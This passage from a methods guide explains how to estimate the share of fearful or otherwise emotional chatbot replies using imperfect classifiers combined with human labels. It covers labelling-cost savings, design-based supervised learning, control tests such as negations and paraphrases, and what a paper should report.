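The table applies the formula to the example and to three labels from SamLowe's model, using its error rates on the GoEmotions test comments.

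| Case | True share | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, as in the example | 2% | 0.60 | 5% | 10% |
| Fewer missed replies | 2% | 0.90 | 5% | 23% |
| Fewer false flags | 2% | 0.60 | 1% | 32% |
| Both | 2% | 0.90 | 1% | 57% |
| The first classifier, with a common emotion | 30% | 0.60 | 5% | 38% |
| SamLowe, annoyance | 5.9% | 0.62 | 12% | 11% |
| SamLowe, anger | 3.6% | 0.60 | 2.7% | 25% |
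| SamLowe, gratitude | 6.5% | 0.88 | 0.3% | 84% |

A classifier therefore saves the most work when the emotion is common or when false flags are very rare. The figures for SamLowe's model come from its own test set, so it could save much less work on chatbot replies.

Researchers can also use the formula to plan how many replies to label. Suppose 2% of one chatbot's replies are fearful and 4% of another's. Without a classifier, a researcher needs about 1,140 human labels per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The classifier in the first row would reduce this to about 970, and the one in the fourth row to about 390.

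Giving both chatbots the same prompts may further reduce the number of human labels needed. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied this for machine translation, where people and automatic metrics score each system's translation of a sentence. Comparing two systems on the same sentences was generally more efficient than comparing them on different sentences. When the sentences are the same, the saving depends on how well the metric predicts the difference between the two human scores. They recommend choosing metrics by the share of human labels saved. A metric that reliably gives worse translations higher scores can still save labels, because its scores can be given a negative weight.

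With very few human labels, the weight is uncertain and can make the estimate worse. For one version of the weighted method, *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives 1/√(n/2 − 2) as a rough minimum for the correlation between classifier and human labels, where n is the number of human labels. The minimum is 0.06 with 500 labels and 0.35 with 20. The fear classifier's correlation is 0.32, so with 20 labels the researcher would do better to use the human labels alone.

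### Choosing which texts to label

A researcher who wants more fearful replies in the sample can label a larger share of the flagged replies than of the unflagged ones. For example, people could use the 500 labels on 110 of the 610 flagged replies in the large collection and 390 of the 9,390 unflagged ones. At the rates above, they would find about 25 fearful replies instead of 10, and the margin of error would fall from 1.2 points to about 1.0.

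The calculation then has to allow for the unequal chances of selection, about 18% for a flagged reply and 4% for an unflagged one. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, provide a general method, design-based supervised learning. It gives every text a corrected label:

ỹ = g + (R/π)(y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, y is the human label, and π is the text's chance of selection. R is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they didn't. An unlabelled text keeps its prediction. For a labelled text, the formula divides the prediction error by π, so an error on an unflagged reply counts about 24 times, to account for similar replies that nobody labelled.

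The average of the corrected labels estimates the share of fearful replies. Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to see whether fear depends on the model or the topic of the prompt. The method needs no assumption about how the classifier errs, but every text must have a known, non-zero chance of being selected for labelling, so researchers can't simply label whichever replies look interesting.

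Ignoring classifier errors in a regression can make confidence intervals misleading, even if the errors are rare. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, only 40% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. They also estimated how common each of six emotions was in 498 texts, using 100 human labels and a language model with 70% accuracy. The table shows the results averaged over the emotions, with bias and typical error in percentage points.

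| Method | Bias | 95% intervals containing the true share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's labels alone | 2.0 | 67% | 2.9 |
| Human labels alone | 0.1 | 94% | 3.7 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 0.1 | 94% | 3.2 |

The language model's labels had the smallest typical error, because their bias was modest and 100 human labels leave a lot of random error. But a third of the intervals computed from the model's labels missed the true value. The combined method's typical error was about 14% lower than that of the human labels alone, so it would need roughly a quarter fewer human labels to match their accuracy.

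### Cheap controls

A study can expose some problems before anyone labels hundreds of replies, for example by scoring calm texts about a frightening subject, such as the health leaflets suggested earlier. Even if the classifier flags none of 100 such texts, its false positive rate on them could still be as high as 3%. If only 2% of replies are fearful, a 3% rate would produce more false flags than correct ones, so a classifier that passes this test still needs to be checked on a target sample.

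Negated sentences test whether a classifier reacts to single words. The fear score should be lower for "I'm not worried about the results" than for "I'm worried about the results". People should label these pairs too, because a denial can still express emotion. Many readers would hear some anger in "I'm not angry, I just expected better."

Paraphrases can also test how sensitive a classifier is to wording. SamLowe's classifier seemed to rely on words such as "celebrate" when it labelled replies to hate speech as joy. A researcher could change "we should celebrate our differences" to "we should respect our differences" and measure how far the joy score falls. If the label changes but readers see no change in tone, the classifier is reacting to the word. A language model can easily write many paraphrases, but readers need to check them because rewriting can also weaken the emotion.

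Finally, researchers can repeat the analysis with a classifier trained on a different dataset, as *Fear Is Not Always Fear* recommends. This requires no new labels, but if the two classifiers disagree about which chatbot is more fearful, only human labels can settle the question. Even when the classifiers agree, they may share an error. Researchers can usefully compare how the classifiers rank the texts as well as how many they flag.

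### What a paper should report

Fiedler's checklist for LLM judges asks for error rates and intervals for each model and a clear account of any correction. Most of it applies to emotion classifiers too. Together with the checks above, it suggests that a paper should report:

- which emotion the labels stand for (expressed, felt or perceived), and whether they apply to sentences, replies or whole conversations
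- the exact version of the classifier or judge, any prompt, and how the researchers set the thresholds
- how they chose the target sample, how many texts people labelled from each model, what the labellers could see, and how far they agreed on each emotion
- the four counts of flagged and unflagged texts with and without the emotion, for each emotion and model, so that readers can calculate the error rates themselves
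- the flagged share, the corrected share and the share from human labels alone, with intervals and the name of the correction
- the results of any control texts and of a second classifier, including results that weaken the conclusion
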